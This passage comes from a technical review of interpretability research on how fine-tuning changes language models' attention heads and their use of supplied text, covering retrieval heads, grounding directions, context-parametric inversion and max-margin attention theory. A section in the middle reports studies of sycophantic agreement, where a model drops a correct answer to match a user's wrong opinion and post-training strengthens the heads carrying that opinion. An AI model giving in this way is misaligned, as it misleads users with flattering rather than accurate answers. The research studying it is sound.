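| Goat-7B | 82% | 73% | 81% |
| FLoat-7B | 82% | 72% | 79% |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored 2% or less. LLaMA's circuit works better in Goat than in LLaMA, so fine-tuning improved how these heads perform. The circuit recovers 88% or more of the fine-tuned models' performance, as Prakash and colleagues stress, but most of that performance was there before fine-tuning. The original circuit accounts for only 7 of the 16 points that Goat gained.

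Goat's larger circuit includes 54 of the 72 heads in LLaMA's, and Prakash and colleagues take the additional heads as a sign that fine-tuning inserts new components, which seems to count against the view. But many of those heads could already do useful work in LLaMA. With only the heads in Goat's circuit working, LLaMA reaches 77%, which is 11 points better than the whole model and most of the way to Goat's score, so some of the heads outside the circuit were lowering LLaMA's score. The researchers needed the fine-tuned model to identify which heads to keep, so this isn't quite an improvement without training. Other kinds of training may do more. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports that post-training for complex reasoning produces new specialised heads.

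To locate the improvement, Prakash and colleagues copied head outputs from the arithmetic-trained models into LLaMA while both processed the same prompt. Copying the outputs of the heads that fetch the object was enough to raise LLaMA's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models. This is weak evidence that fine-tuning improved those heads themselves, because they come last and their outputs already contain the benefit of every earlier improvement.

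Copying the outputs of the heads that transmit the position also raised accuracy substantially. This result is more informative because those heads act before the model has fetched any object, so LLaMA's own fetching heads must have performed better with the improved signal. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have improved selection at least partly by improving the inputs to the fetching heads. The transplant's success also suggests that the models still encode positions in compatible ways, though fine-tuning could have changed this.

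### Attention before and after instruction tuning

Some earlier evidence for this view came from studies that found little change in attention. Gao and colleagues found little difference between LLaMA and its instruction-tuned versions on plain sentences. They also compared the models with people, using eye-movement records from 52 native and 56 non-native speakers of English who had read the same science articles. For each layer, they tested how well a weighted combination of its heads' attention predicted how often a reader's eyes moved back from one word to another. They divided the result by how well readers predict one another, so 100% would mean that a model resembles a reader as closely as other readers do.

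Instruction tuning slightly lowered this resemblance to human eye movements. For native speakers, LLaMA-7B's best layer scored 53.0%, against 52.5% for Alpaca and 51.9% for Vicuna, its instruction-tuned versions. Model size mattered much more, with LLaMA-65B reaching 64.1%. The comparison fits the idea that instruction tuning leaves general reading mostly as it was, though human eye movements aren't a standard for good selection.

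Gao and colleagues put a request to translate or paraphrase in front of each sentence and measured how much this changed attention within the sentence. In the base model, LLaMA, attention changed a good deal, especially in the early layers, but the effect faded in the deeper ones. In the fine-tuned models Alpaca and Vicuna, it grew in the deeper layers. A prefix of random words did not produce this rise. So the base model already responded to instructions, and fine-tuning extended the response into the layers closest to the output. The study did not test whether the new attention was better suited to translating or paraphrasing.

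Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked at heads with a clearer role in selection. They hid a short sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked a question that only the sentence answers. They scored each head by the share of the sentence's tokens that received the head's strongest attention as the model copied them into its answer. Only about 3% to 6% of heads scored above 10%. Disabling roughly the top 50 brought every model's score on the test below 50%, while disabling random heads did much less harm.

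The same attention heads retrieved information before and after fine-tuning. Across heads, the retrieval scores of base models and their chat or long-context versions correlated at more than 0.8. Models from different families correlated at less than 0.1, but this is a weak comparison because there is no reason to expect heads with the same number in Llama and Qwen to have the same function. The high correlation supports the idea that pretraining builds the retrieving heads, but it doesn't show whether fine-tuning makes them retrieve more reliably.

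### Nine kinds of training from one starting point

Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in nine ways and compared the resulting models' context grounding.

For the main test they used CounterFact, a collection of simple facts paired with false alternatives. They first found 1,089 facts that the starting model could complete from memory. They then put the false version in front of each and counted the responses that contained only the false answer ($C$) or only the memorized one ($M$). The grounding score is

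$$\frac{C}{C+M}$$

which leaves out responses that contain both answers or neither.

| Training | What the training rewarded or taught | Grounding score |
|---|---|---|
| None | (starting model) | 0.558 |
| GRPO | Correct answers | 0.569 |
| GRPO | Correct answers, with a prompt that stresses evidence | 0.595 |
| GRPO | Correct answers and citations | 0.563 |
| GRPO | Correct answers that the supplied text makes more likely | 0.577 |
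| GRPO | The false answer in the supplied text | 0.566 |
| SFT | Ordinary questions without conflicts | 0.583 |
| SFT | A mixture of conflicting, ordinary and irrelevant text | 0.602 |
| SFT | Mostly text that conflicts with memory | 0.620 |
| DPO | Preference pairs about conflicting text | 0.646 |

None of the GRPO recipes had much effect. The best one gained less when the researchers repeated it with other random seeds, averaging 0.017 over four runs, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Rewarding correct answers did improve performance on HotpotQA, the question set used for this training, raising the F1 score, which measures word overlap with the right answer, from 0.442 to 0.563.

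One possible reason is that GRPO could learn nothing from the reward on 61% of the training questions, because all eight responses to each of them scored the same and none was above average. Gupta and Gupta tried a short round of SFT first so that the answer from the supplied text would appear more often. This raised grounding by 0.023, but GRPO then added only 0.001. The proportion of questions with identical rewards had hardly changed, so the experiment doesn't show whether this was the reason. GRPO could also do better with other rewards, and they cite work in which RL improved grounding by rewarding the use of evidence directly.

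SFT on conflicting text produced a moderate gain, 0.044 more than SFT on ordinary questions. DPO produced the largest gain, particularly on ConFiQA, the dataset that supplied its preference pairs. On ConFiQA, DPO raised the score from 0.586 to 0.964, and four other models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families also reached 0.94 or higher.

The score of 0.964 overstates how general the improvement was. The same training brought the model only to 0.646 on CounterFact, whose prompts, unlike ConFiQA's, are plain text without a chat template. On FaithEval, another test with false passages, the score rose from 0.684 to 0.716. The scoring method may also exaggerate the gain, because it checks only for the words of each answer. When another language model judged which answer each response committed to, the proportion following the ConFiQA text rose from 0.46 to 0.70, though this proportion counts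 all responses and so isn't directly comparable with the grounding score.

Gupta and Gupta disabled each of the model's 336 heads in turn and listed the eight that mattered most for following the supplied text. They repeated the search from scratch in six of the trained models. Each time, seven or eight of the top eight were the same as in the starting model. For a matched task that tests recall of memorized facts, none of the top eight were the same.

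They also disabled the eight grounding heads together, which reversed the model's preference between the answers in 84% of cases on the conflict task but in fewer than 1% on the recall task. So the overlap isn't just due to some heads being important for every task. But the GRPO models kept all eight heads and hardly improved, so keeping the same heads can't by itself explain a gain. Fine-tuning from the same weights will tend to leave many heads with the same functions, even if something else causes the improvement.

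### Adding and subtracting the grounding direction

Gupta and Gupta's second method tests the cause of the gains more directly. Before any training, they collected the starting model's vectors at the last token of the prompt in layer 21 of 28. They averaged the vectors from prompts where the model followed the supplied text, and did the same for prompts where it gave the memorized answer. The difference between the two averages is the grounding direction $d$. They could then push the model along this direction as it wrote its response, replacing each last-token vector $h$ with

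$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

A positive $\alpha$ should make the model follow the text more, and a negative $\alpha$ should make it rely more on memory. Random directions of the same length served as a control.

If DPO works by strengthening something already there, adding $d$ to the starting model should reproduce part of its effect. The researchers tested this on 137 ConFiQA questions that the starting model could answer from memory. The starting model followed the text on 0.467 of them and the DPO model on 0.759. Adding the direction raised the starting model to 0.569, at the largest strength that passed their checks for side effects. This recovers

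$$\frac{0.569-0.467}{0.759-0.467}\approx 35\%$$

of DPO's gain without training. It changed the outcome on about 14 questions, all in the intended direction, and random directions had no such effect. But simply rewording the prompt to present the passage as someone's opinion, and asking for the answer in that person's opinion, worked almost as well (0.555). This supports the view in its own way, since a prompt can only bring out what a model can already do. The other 65% of DPO's gain could still come from something new.

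Subtracting the direction from the trained models had a larger effect. The DPO model then followed the text on 42.5% of the questions, compared with 70.1% when the researchers subtracted a random direction. For the model trained with SFT on conflicting text, the figures were 26.7% and 67.2%. Gupta and Gupta conclude that both gains depend largely on mechanisms the starting model already had.

The subtraction is an imprecise test of this, though. It took both models below the 0.467 that the starting model scored on a similar set of questions, so it removed more than training had added. If the starting model needs a direction for grounding, subtracting it would probably still hurt the trained models, even if their gain came from somewhere else. About half of the DPO model's fall came from a rise in the proportion of responses that gave both answers or neither, from 0.27 to 0.41, rather than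 from a return to memorized answers.

Two further findings make strengthening more plausible. The direction barely changed during DPO, with a cosine similarity to the original of at least 0.968 at every checkpoint, although over 90% of the total gain in grounding came in the first fifth of training. DPO also tended to change the model's answer on questions where the starting model had already been close to choosing the text. Both findings would be expected if training mostly adjusts a selection process the model already had. Neither rules out a change along another direction the study did not measure.

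### Following text and judging its relevance

Gupta and Gupta's starting model had already gone through instruction tuning. "Already there" therefore means that the selection mechanism was present before the last round of training, and the instruction tuning could have created it.

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence that the ability to select predates fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to use or ignore a passage on request, and found a single direction in layer 16 that controls the choice. They then removed the request from the prompt and set the value along that direction by hand. They counted a question as correct only if the model gave the passage's answer at one setting and the memorized answer at the other.

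The fine-tuned model got 83% of questions right in this way, and the instruct model without the additional fine-tuning got 73%. The base model got 0% when its prompt contained only the passage and question, but it did better than the fine-tuned model when the prompt also included ten worked examples. So in Llama, pretraining alone seems to produce a direction that can control the choice, but the base model needs examples to use that direction for this task. This fits the idea that fine-tuning makes a model use its existing mechanisms more often.

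A more serious limit is that Gupta and Gupta's tests don't measure whether a model can judge relevance. The supplied text is false but always on topic, so a model that followed every passage would get a perfect score.

Their own results suggest that grounding and selection can improve separately. HotpotQA questions come with a mix of relevant and irrelevant passages. GRPO improved the model's answers to these questions while barely changing grounding, whereas DPO greatly improved grounding but left the HotpotQA score almost unchanged. In larger models DPO lowered the score, from 0.566 to 0.536 in Qwen2.5-3B and by 0.095 in Llama-3.2-3B. HotpotQA isn't a clean test of selection, since the GRPO gain may partly reflect learning to write answers in the expected form, but these results are still a reason not to treat grounding as a substitute for selection.

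Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026), in *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, found a similar gap when they followed Llama and OLMo models through fine-tuning. During SFT, the models became more inclined to use a passage if it was short, fluent and similar in wording to the question. Their accuracy, measured by whether they gave the answer the passage supports, did not improve along with this preference. Wangsajaya and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches a shortcut rather than a real assessment of relevance. That may be too strong, since wording shared with the question is a crude sign of relevance. Fluency and brevity are not signs of relevance, however, and a model that favours them may pass over a useful passage because it is badly written.

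### Heads that carry a user's opinion

If fine-tuning strengthens existing heads, it matters which ones. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied cases where a model gives up its correct answer to a multiple-choice question after the user states a wrong one. The user's opinion is misleading input, although the model has some reason to treat it as relevant.

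They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each question with and without the opinion, then copied one head's output at a time from the run without it into the run with it. In each run, let $\Delta$ be the model's preference for the correct answer over the user's, measured as the difference between their logits (the scores that the model turns into probabilities). The effect of a head is the fraction of the lost preference that the copying restores:

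$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}-\Delta_{\text{opinion}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}}-\Delta_{\text{opinion}}}$$

A value of 0 means that the head made no difference, and 1 means that copying its output fully restores the original preference.

Heads with a large effect appeared in two separate parts of the network. Those from layer 17 onwards retrieve whichever answer the model is about to give. Chen and colleagues identified these answer-retrieval heads using a version of the question that contains no opinion and swaps the letters of two options. The same late heads mattered there because the model still had to find the right letter. Several layers earlier, a smaller set of heads mattered only when the user had stated an opinion. On questions chosen because the model had given in to the user, copying the outputs of four of these opinion heads reduced its rate of agreement from 100% to 13.5%. Mostly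 the same heads mattered when the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words, so these heads don't simply copy a letter.

The researchers then repeated the experiment on the base model and found that it already had both kinds of head. Seven of the ten strongest early heads and nine of the ten strongest late heads were the same in the two models. The table gives the average effect of the ten heads that were strongest in the instruction-tuned model.

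| Heads | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion heads | 0.051 | 0.116 |
| Answer-retrieval heads | 0.117 | 0.118 |

Post-training more than doubled the effect of the opinion heads and left the answer-retrieval heads almost unchanged. This is the clearest case so far of fine-tuning strengthening some existing heads but not others. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) also reports that the heads responsible for the effects of several kinds of misleading cues exist before alignment training.

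The doubling is probably an overestimate. Choosing the heads that are strongest after training favours those that happened to measure high at that point, and the early heads varied much more between the two models than the late ones did. Across all early heads, the effect grew by about a third. Some of the increase may also come from the prompt format, because the instruction-tuned model received the opinion in a chat template, which marks it as the user's, while the base model received the same words as plain text. The comparison with the base model covers only Llama-3.1-8B.

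Even the smaller figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that strengthening improves selection. A head can gain influence without getting better at separating relevant from irrelevant input, as with the distractor that scored 2.5. Here, post-training increased the influence of heads that carry the user's opinion, which was wrong on these questions.

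## The view that fine-tuning can weaken or misdirect selection

Post-training made the opinion heads in Llama stronger, which is one way fine-tuning can harm selection. Fine-tuning can also make a model use its input less. Many instruction-tuning examples have responses that a model could produce from memory or by continuing the response's opening words. Training on these examples lowers the loss without rewarding careful reading of the prompt.

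Researchers who take this view accept that instruction tuning makes models more useful overall, but argue that some tuned models are worse at using their input than their base models. Showing this requires comparing the two. The comparison is more useful if it also shows whether the tuned model has lost an ability or has stopped using it in some conditions, since an unused ability should be easier to restore.

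### Finding a sentence with and without the chat template

In *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) compared eight base models of 7 to 27 billion parameters with their developers' instruction-tuned versions. The models had to find a sentence hidden in unrelated text, as in the work on retrieval heads. Each model took 400 tests, one for each combination of 20 text lengths and 20 positions for the hidden sentence. The score was recall, the share of the expected answer's keywords that appeared in the model's output. The prompt included the opening words of the answer, so a base model could respond by continuing the text.

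With the chat template applied, six of the eight tuned models had lower recall than their base models. The largest drop was from 100% to 84.7%. Llama-2-7B hardly changed, and one model with a very long context window improved from 86.9% to 95.6%.

When Wang and colleagues removed the template, all eight tuned models scored higher. The model that had fallen to 84.7% recovered to 99.3%. Three models scored above their base models, one equalled its base model's perfect score, and the other four were 0.7 to 2.8 points below. Fine-tuning had therefore left the ability to find the sentence mostly intact, but the models used it less reliably when the template marked the text as coming from a user. This matters in practice because chat assistants nearly always use a template.

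The test is well suited to studying selection because it hides a relevant sentence in irrelevant text, and memorized knowledge is little help. However, the models date from 2023 and 2024, and some were already close to perfect. Llama-3 and Gemma-2 made no errors on texts under 4,000 tokens, even with the template.

### Less attention to the user's text

Wang and colleagues suspected that the tuned models had learned to give less weight to the user's tokens. They measured attention as each model produced the first new word of its answer. At that point the model can attend to the first token, the user's text and question, and the opening words of the answer, which the template marks as the assistant's. They left out attention to the template's own markers and rescaled the rest to sum to one. In every model, the template reduced the share of attention on the user's tokens and raised the share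 on the assistant's.

This measurement comes from one head in one middle layer, and the researchers chose the head that attended most to the user's tokens without the template. Like choosing the opinion heads that were strongest after training, this choice probably exaggerates the difference. The measurement also compares each tuned model with itself in two formats, not with its base model, so it doesn't show that training caused the difference. Attention to the user's tokens fell even in the models that still found the sentence every time.

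To test the explanation more directly, they steered attention back towards the user's text. In one head per layer, they multiplied the attention to all other tokens by a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, then rescaled the weights to sum to one. If the user's tokens had an attention share of $u$, their new share is

$$\frac{u}{u+\alpha(1-u)}$$

For example, with $\alpha=0.5$, a share of one half becomes two thirds. The method requires custom code for computing attention and was applied only to two Llama-2 models.

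| Test | Model | Template on | Template on, with steering | Template off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden sentence (recall) | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| Hidden sentence (recall) | Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.921 | 0.938 | 0.958 |
| DROP (% correct) | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 44.2 | 44.2 | – |
| DROP (% correct) | Llama-2-13B-Chat | 46.2 | 45.8 | – |

In the larger model, steering recovered a little under half as much as removing the template did. This is modest support for the explanation, since the researchers chose the best of six values of $\alpha$ for each model on the retrieval test itself. On DROP, which asks questions that require counting, sorting or adding up facts from a passage, steering slightly lowered both models' scores. Attending to the user's text as a whole may not help much when the model must also keep track of its own intermediate results. Wang and colleagues accept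 that attention may not fully explain the bias.

### Marking the examples that depend on the prompt

If the bias comes from training examples that hardly need the prompt, labelling the ones that do need it should help. To find them, Wang and colleagues ran a small tuned model, TinyLlama, over three public instruction-tuning datasets. For each token of a response, they found the head in a middle layer that attended most to the user's tokens and recorded the share of its attention that went to them. They averaged these shares over the response and counted the example as context-dependent if the average exceeded 0.6. Only 10% of the instructions in ShareGPT were context-dependent by this measure, compared with 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM.

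They then added a special indicator token to those instructions and fine-tuned three base models as usual. At test time, a user adds the same token to the prompt when they want the model to rely on the supplied text.

With the indicator, all nine combinations of model and dataset improved on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, by 0.2 to 2.9 points. Recall on the hidden-sentence test changed most in Llama-2-7B trained on ShareGPT, rising from 0.34 to 0.70. But the same model's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of general helpfulness, fell from 6.5 to 5.7. Two of the other eight combinations also scored lower on MT-Bench, and recall fell slightly in one. The model may learn more from the indicator than attention to the prompt, because it can also associate the indicator with whatever style the selected examples share.

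### Reliance on supplied text rises, then falls

Comparing a base model with a finished chat model can't show when during training the harm occurs. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, followed Llama-2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B through instruction tuning on public datasets and tested them every 50 steps. The tests measured context grounding in three ways:

- Biographies credit famous work to the wrong person, such as the *Mona Lisa* to Enrico Fermi.
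- Passages about invented world events contradict known facts. In one, an earthquake leads Afghanistan to move its capital to Herat.
- Instructions ask for an altered quotation, such as a version of "Absence makes the heart grow fonder" that ends in "heavy".

During Llama-2-7B's training on the Tülu dataset, its accuracy on the invented events rose from 40% to almost 90% early on, then gradually declined. Its accuracy on the altered quotations rose from 40% to 70% before falling. Meanwhile, the average score on four standard benchmarks, including SQuAD, kept rising, so the benchmarks alone would not have shown the decline.

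The pattern appeared in all three models, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Telling the model to answer only from the supplied text did not prevent it. The peak often came well before the model had seen the whole dataset once, so the pattern was not ordinary overfitting, in which a model begins to memorize examples it has seen many times.

Goyal and colleagues tested two possible causes of the fall in grounding by changing the training data. Memorizing facts that contradicted the test passages did not seem to explain it, because grounding still fell on questions about capitals after they removed every example that mentioned a country or its capital. A shortage of examples with supplied text did not seem to explain it either, because training only on the 30% or so that included such text, or on SQuAD, where the passage always contains the answer, produced the same fall.

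Removing examples whose supplied text was redundant nearly eliminated the fall in grounding. Text is redundant when the model can answer without it. For example, a model needs a passage to answer which instrument Emmy loved playing, but it can answer the same question about Einstein from memory. The researchers estimated redundancy by how well the model predicted the response without the passage, and removed the most predictable quarter of the examples. Grounding then barely declined in the model trained on the Alpaca dataset, and did not decline in the one trained on SQuAD.

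This evidence is stronger than that for most explanations of fine-tuning, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the effect largely went away. But the filter may not isolate that cause, because responses that are easy to predict without the passage may also be shorter or more formulaic, and either trait could contribute to the effect.

### How redundant examples could redirect attention

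A small theoretical model shows why grounding might rise before it falls. Goyal and colleagues analyse a transformer with one layer and one head that reads a context token $c$, a subject token $s$ and a relation token. In the prompt "Bangkok, Thailand, capital", Bangkok is the context and Thailand is the subject. The head starts with equal attention to those two tokens and none to the relation. Let $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_s$ be its attention weights, and let $v(c)$ and $v(s)$ be what each token adds to the scores of the possible answers. For one training example, gradient descent changes the context's attention score relative to the subject's in proportion to

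$$\sigma_c\,\sigma_s\,\big(v(c)-v(s)\big)\cdot(e_a-p)$$

Here $p$ holds the model's probabilities for the possible answers, and $e_a$ has a 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. Their difference is the model's error, which shrinks as the model gives the correct answer a higher probability.

If the model doesn't know a fact, only the context supports the correct answer, so the expression is positive and attention moves towards the context. If it does know the fact, the subject supports the answer more strongly than the context does, so attention moves towards the subject. At first the unknown facts have larger errors and contribute most to the update. Once the model has learned to read the context, those errors are small, and the known facts move attention back towards the subject. The model can also answer the known facts from the context, but answering from the subject lowers the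 loss a little further.

The proof covers two updates with the value matrix frozen. It shows that redundant examples can cause the reversal at some learning rate, but not that they always do. In Llama-2-7B, attention to the context, averaged over the layers, also rose and then fell during training on Alpaca. Goyal and colleagues present this as consistent with the theory but make no causal claim, because later tokens in a deep network already contain information from the context. A head that attends to the question may be getting information that an earlier head copied from the passage.

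### Remedies and their costs

The theory suggests adding examples in which the supplied text contradicts what the model knows, so that attending to the subject gives the wrong answer. When Goyal and colleagues added such examples to Alpaca, equal to 10% of its size, grounding improved on the false biographies, which resemble the added examples. It did not improve on the altered quotations, and accuracy on SQuAD fell from 76% to 62%. In Gupta and Gupta's comparison, the gain from DPO was also much larger on questions similar to those in training.

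Another remedy is to train only the query and key matrices, so that the model is less able to store new facts in its value matrices and MLPs. This helped with the invented events but not the biographies or quotations, and it can lower benchmark scores.

One might instead train on tasks that always need the supplied text. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) reports that this made Vicuna-7B more faithful to its input but lowered its instruction-following scores by 37.9%. Shorter responses accounted for only part of the drop. The more recent *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues) found that models trained on examples with supplied text attend to it more strongly, ground their answers in it better, and rely less on memorized knowledge. So the mix of training examples matters a good deal, but emphasizing one ability tends to weaken others.

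### Newer models and false statements

Two studies from 2026 compare base and tuned versions of newer models, and both mostly find that the tuned models follow supplied text less. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) tested three pairs of models with 3 or 4 billion parameters. They gave each model a false fact, either in a single sentence or in a coherent passage that elaborated on it. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

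| Model | Sentence, base | Sentence, tuned | Passage, base | Passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.675 | 0.263 | 0.983 | 0.954 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.645 | 0.220 | 1.000 | 0.878 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.870 | 0.369 | 0.997 | 0.992 |

The base and tuned models received identical prompts without a chat template, so the template can't explain the difference. Largely the same heads mattered before and after tuning, which is consistent with the view that fine-tuning adjusts existing mechanisms, and in this case the adjustment favoured memory.

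Pandere and colleagues interpret the fall as healthy scepticism towards unsupported claims. That may be right, but the single-sentence prompt states the false fact and then repeats that sentence up to its last word. Base models are good at continuing repetitions, so some of their apparent trust in the sentence may be copying. The passages add evidence, but they also repeat the false answer several times and end with an explicit question, so it isn't clear which of these differences led the tuned models to give the false answer.

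Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, used more varied wording, expressing 3,462 false statements in 19 ways, such as a command to remember the statement, a brother's belief or a claim from an authority. They asked each model two yes-or-no questions, one about the true answer and one about the false one, and counted the model as following the text only if both replies agreed with it. Their 16 usable models came from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families and had up to 30 billion parameters. Most tuned models followed the false statements about as often as their base models, or less often. Qwen3-8B was the main exception, agreeing with them 18.1% more after tuning. Larger Llama and Gemma models also followed them less than smaller ones.

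These results confirm that newer tuned models often rely less on text that contradicts their memory, but they don't show that selection got worse. Both studies use only false statements, so a model that had learned to ignore all supplied text would score the same as one that had learned to spot falsehoods. Failures on Goyal and colleagues' altered quotations are harder to defend as good selection, because the user asks for the unusual ending and there is no falsehood to reject. Wang and colleagues' hidden sentences also avoid this problem, but those results come from the older models.

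Much less is known about RL stages. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reviews studies of conflicts between text and memory and notes that none compares the same model before and after RL. The GRPO models in Gupta and Gupta's comparison barely changed in grounding, but that result comes from one small starting model.

### A preference for text that is easy to use

Fine-tuning can also change which passages a model uses. Wangsajaya and colleagues observed a preference during SFT for short, fluent passages similar to the question. They measured the effect of each characteristic by AUROC. For similarity, this is the probability that a randomly chosen passage from which the model answered correctly is more similar to its question than one where the model failed. A value of 0.5 means similarity makes no difference.

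During SFT, the AUROC for similarity rose, while the values for length and for perplexity (how hard the text is for the model to predict) fell. The same changes appeared in four Llama and OLMo models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained one of these, Llama-3.2-1B, themselves so that they could test it at many points. Its accuracy on the two question-answering datasets stayed between about 80% and 90% throughout, so the model came to fail on different passages without failing on more of them.

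DPO then returned the preferences in Llama-3.2-1B to roughly where they were before SFT, but in Llama-3.1-8B it strengthened the preference for passages similar to the question. Wangsajaya and colleagues attribute this difference to the preference data. In the larger model's data, the chosen responses averaged 0.031 higher in similarity than the rejected ones, compared with 0.008 higher in the smaller model's data. Across the characteristics they measured, a model's preference after DPO broadly went in the same direction as the difference between chosen and rejected responses. This pattern was less consistent on a third dataset, where the model checks claims against evidence. RLVR mostly kept the preferences in the same direction as after DPO.

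This explanation is plausible, since DPO rewards whatever separates chosen from rejected responses, but the evidence for it is thin. The two Llama models differ in size and SFT data as well as preference data, and the researchers did not alter the preference data to see whether the effect changed. Some of the differences between chosen and rejected responses are also hard to interpret. In the larger model's data, the rejected responses have an average reading-ease score of −166, on a scale where ordinary prose falls between 0 and 100. A minority of garbled or unusually formatted responses may explain that average. In the smaller model's data, the chosen and rejected responses differ in average length by 0.1 characters out of more than 1,800, which is unlikely to have taught the model anything.

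### Attention drawn away from the subject of a question

Selection can also fail within a short question. In "What is Edwin Wallock's occupation?", the name determines the answer, while the other words only indicate the kind of answer. A model that neglects the name can still guess "actor", which is often right for people in a question set.

Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, argue that fine-tuning on little-known facts encourages this kind of guessing. The model learns to attend to the generic words of a question at the expense of its subject, which they call attention imbalance. Their analysis uses a one-layer model much like Goyal and colleagues', and the update has the same form, with the subject in place of the context and the generic words in place of the subject.

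They define the salience $S$ of a fact as the score that the subject's value vector gives to the correct answer, which is roughly how strongly the model has stored the fact. Training moves attention towards the subject when salience is high. When salience is low, the generic words in the question may predict the answer better than the subject does, and attention moves to them. Because those words recur in every question of the same type, training on one obscure person's occupation reduces attention to the name in all questions about occupations.

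The stored facts can remain intact. Ghosal and colleagues prove that a model with the same value matrix can answer every question correctly under even attention and fail on some questions under unbalanced attention. The model fails on a fact when the attention weight on the subject falls to about $d/S$ or below, where $d$ is a constant and $S$ is how strongly the fact is stored. A fact stored twice as strongly therefore needs about half as much attention, so the damage should be greatest for weakly stored facts.

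To test this in Llama-2-7B, they built two training sets with the same kinds of questions and the same three answers, but one covered well-known subjects and the other obscure ones. For example, one set asked for Chrysler's country and the other for that of Robinson, a much more obscure subject, and the answer to both was "USA". The test questions had different answers, so repeating an answer from training could not help. The model trained on well-known subjects got 44.5% right, and the one trained on obscure subjects got 37.4%. The two models did about equally well on the most popular fifth of the test subjects, but the one trained on well-known subjects did better on less popular ones, as the theory predicts.

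The model trained on well-known subjects also attended more to the subject's name. Because both models were fine-tuned, this comparison doesn't show whether training on obscure facts lowered attention to the name or training on famous ones raised it. Both models did much better than the base model, which scored 20.1% from a prompt alone. Training on obscure facts helped less than training on famous ones, but it did not make the model worse at answering questions.

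The same ordering appeared on history questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Llama scored 61.4% after training on the examples it knew best and 55.6% after training on those it knew least, and Mistral-7B scored 68.7% and 59.4%. Training on the whole set gave results in between. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) offers more recent and somewhat similar evidence from OLMo 3 7B, though it did not test attention. It reports that SFT on responses rewritten to match what the model already knows gave a higher share of supported claims than the developers' own SFT, DPO or RLVR versions.

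Ghosal and colleagues' advice to favour well-known facts may conflict with what Goyal and colleagues found. In Goyal and colleagues' theory, training on examples that only require the model to recall facts it already knows increases attention to the subject, which reduces attention to the passage when a prompt contains one. Training that helps a model recall facts could therefore make it rely less on the passage. When Goyal and colleagues removed the examples with redundant context, the model's answers stayed grounded in the context, but its benchmark scores fell. A trade-off between recall and use of context would explain the lower scores, but so would having a quarter less training data.

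## Can training separate relevant from irrelevant tokens in principle?

Goyal and colleagues and Ghosal and colleagues used one-layer models to explain how selection fails, attention imbalance included. Very similar models can also show training finding the relevant token and ignoring everything else. The outcome depends on the assumptions, especially on how many tokens are relevant and what makes them so. Liu, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Tackling the Inherent Difficulty of Noise Filtering in RAG*, take the pessimistic side and argue that the structure of attention makes ordinary fine-tuning a poor way to filter out irrelevant text. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model documents from a search along with the question.)

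### How the gradient moves attention

Imagine a model with a single attention head, whose output goes straight to a fixed classifier. Let $\gamma_j$ be the usefulness of token $j$, meaning how far the value copied from it pushes the classifier towards the correct answer. The total push is $\sum_j a_j\gamma_j$, the average usefulness weighted by attention. To lower the loss, gradient descent pushes the score of token $j$ in proportion to

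$$a_j\Big(\gamma_j-\sum_m a_m\gamma_m\Big)$$

Tokens that are more useful than the current average gain attention, and the rest lose it. In the 100-token example, suppose the relevant token has a usefulness of 1 and the others 0. The relevant token starts with 7% of the attention, so the average usefulness is 0.07. The push on its score is 0.07 × 0.93, or about 0.065, and the push on each of the other scores is about −0.00065. Repeated training steps widen the gap between the scores until the model's error is too small to change them further.

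Usefulness here only means helping to predict the training answers, so the same formula can also produce attention imbalance.

Because of the factor $a_j$ at the front, a token with almost no attention gets almost no push, however useful it is. If the relevant token had started at a score of −6 instead of 2, the push on it would be about 2,600 times weaker. This is one reason to expect fine-tuning to strengthen existing selection more easily than it creates new selection.

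### Max-margin token selection

A real model can't adjust each token's score separately, because changing a query shifts the scores of all tokens in all inputs at once. *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023) works out the result when training adjusts only one query vector $p$, such as that of BERT's summary token, while the keys and the classifier stay fixed.

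They prove that under certain conditions the query keeps getting longer while its direction settles down. The final direction is the solution to

$$\min_p \|p\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad p\cdot(k_{\text{sel}}-k_j)\ge 1$$

where $k_{\text{sel}}$ is the key of the selected token in an input and $k_j$ is the key of any other token in that input. The constraint must hold for every training input. Finding the shortest query that keeps the selected tokens ahead by at least 1 is the same as finding the direction with the widest gap between selected and unselected tokens. A support vector machine, a standard method for classification, separates two classes of points by the same principle.

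Once the vector's direction is right, increasing its length concentrates attention on the relevant token. In the 100-token example, raising that token's score lead from 6 to 10 increases its share of attention from 80% to 99.6%. With unlimited training, the head would attend only to the selected token.

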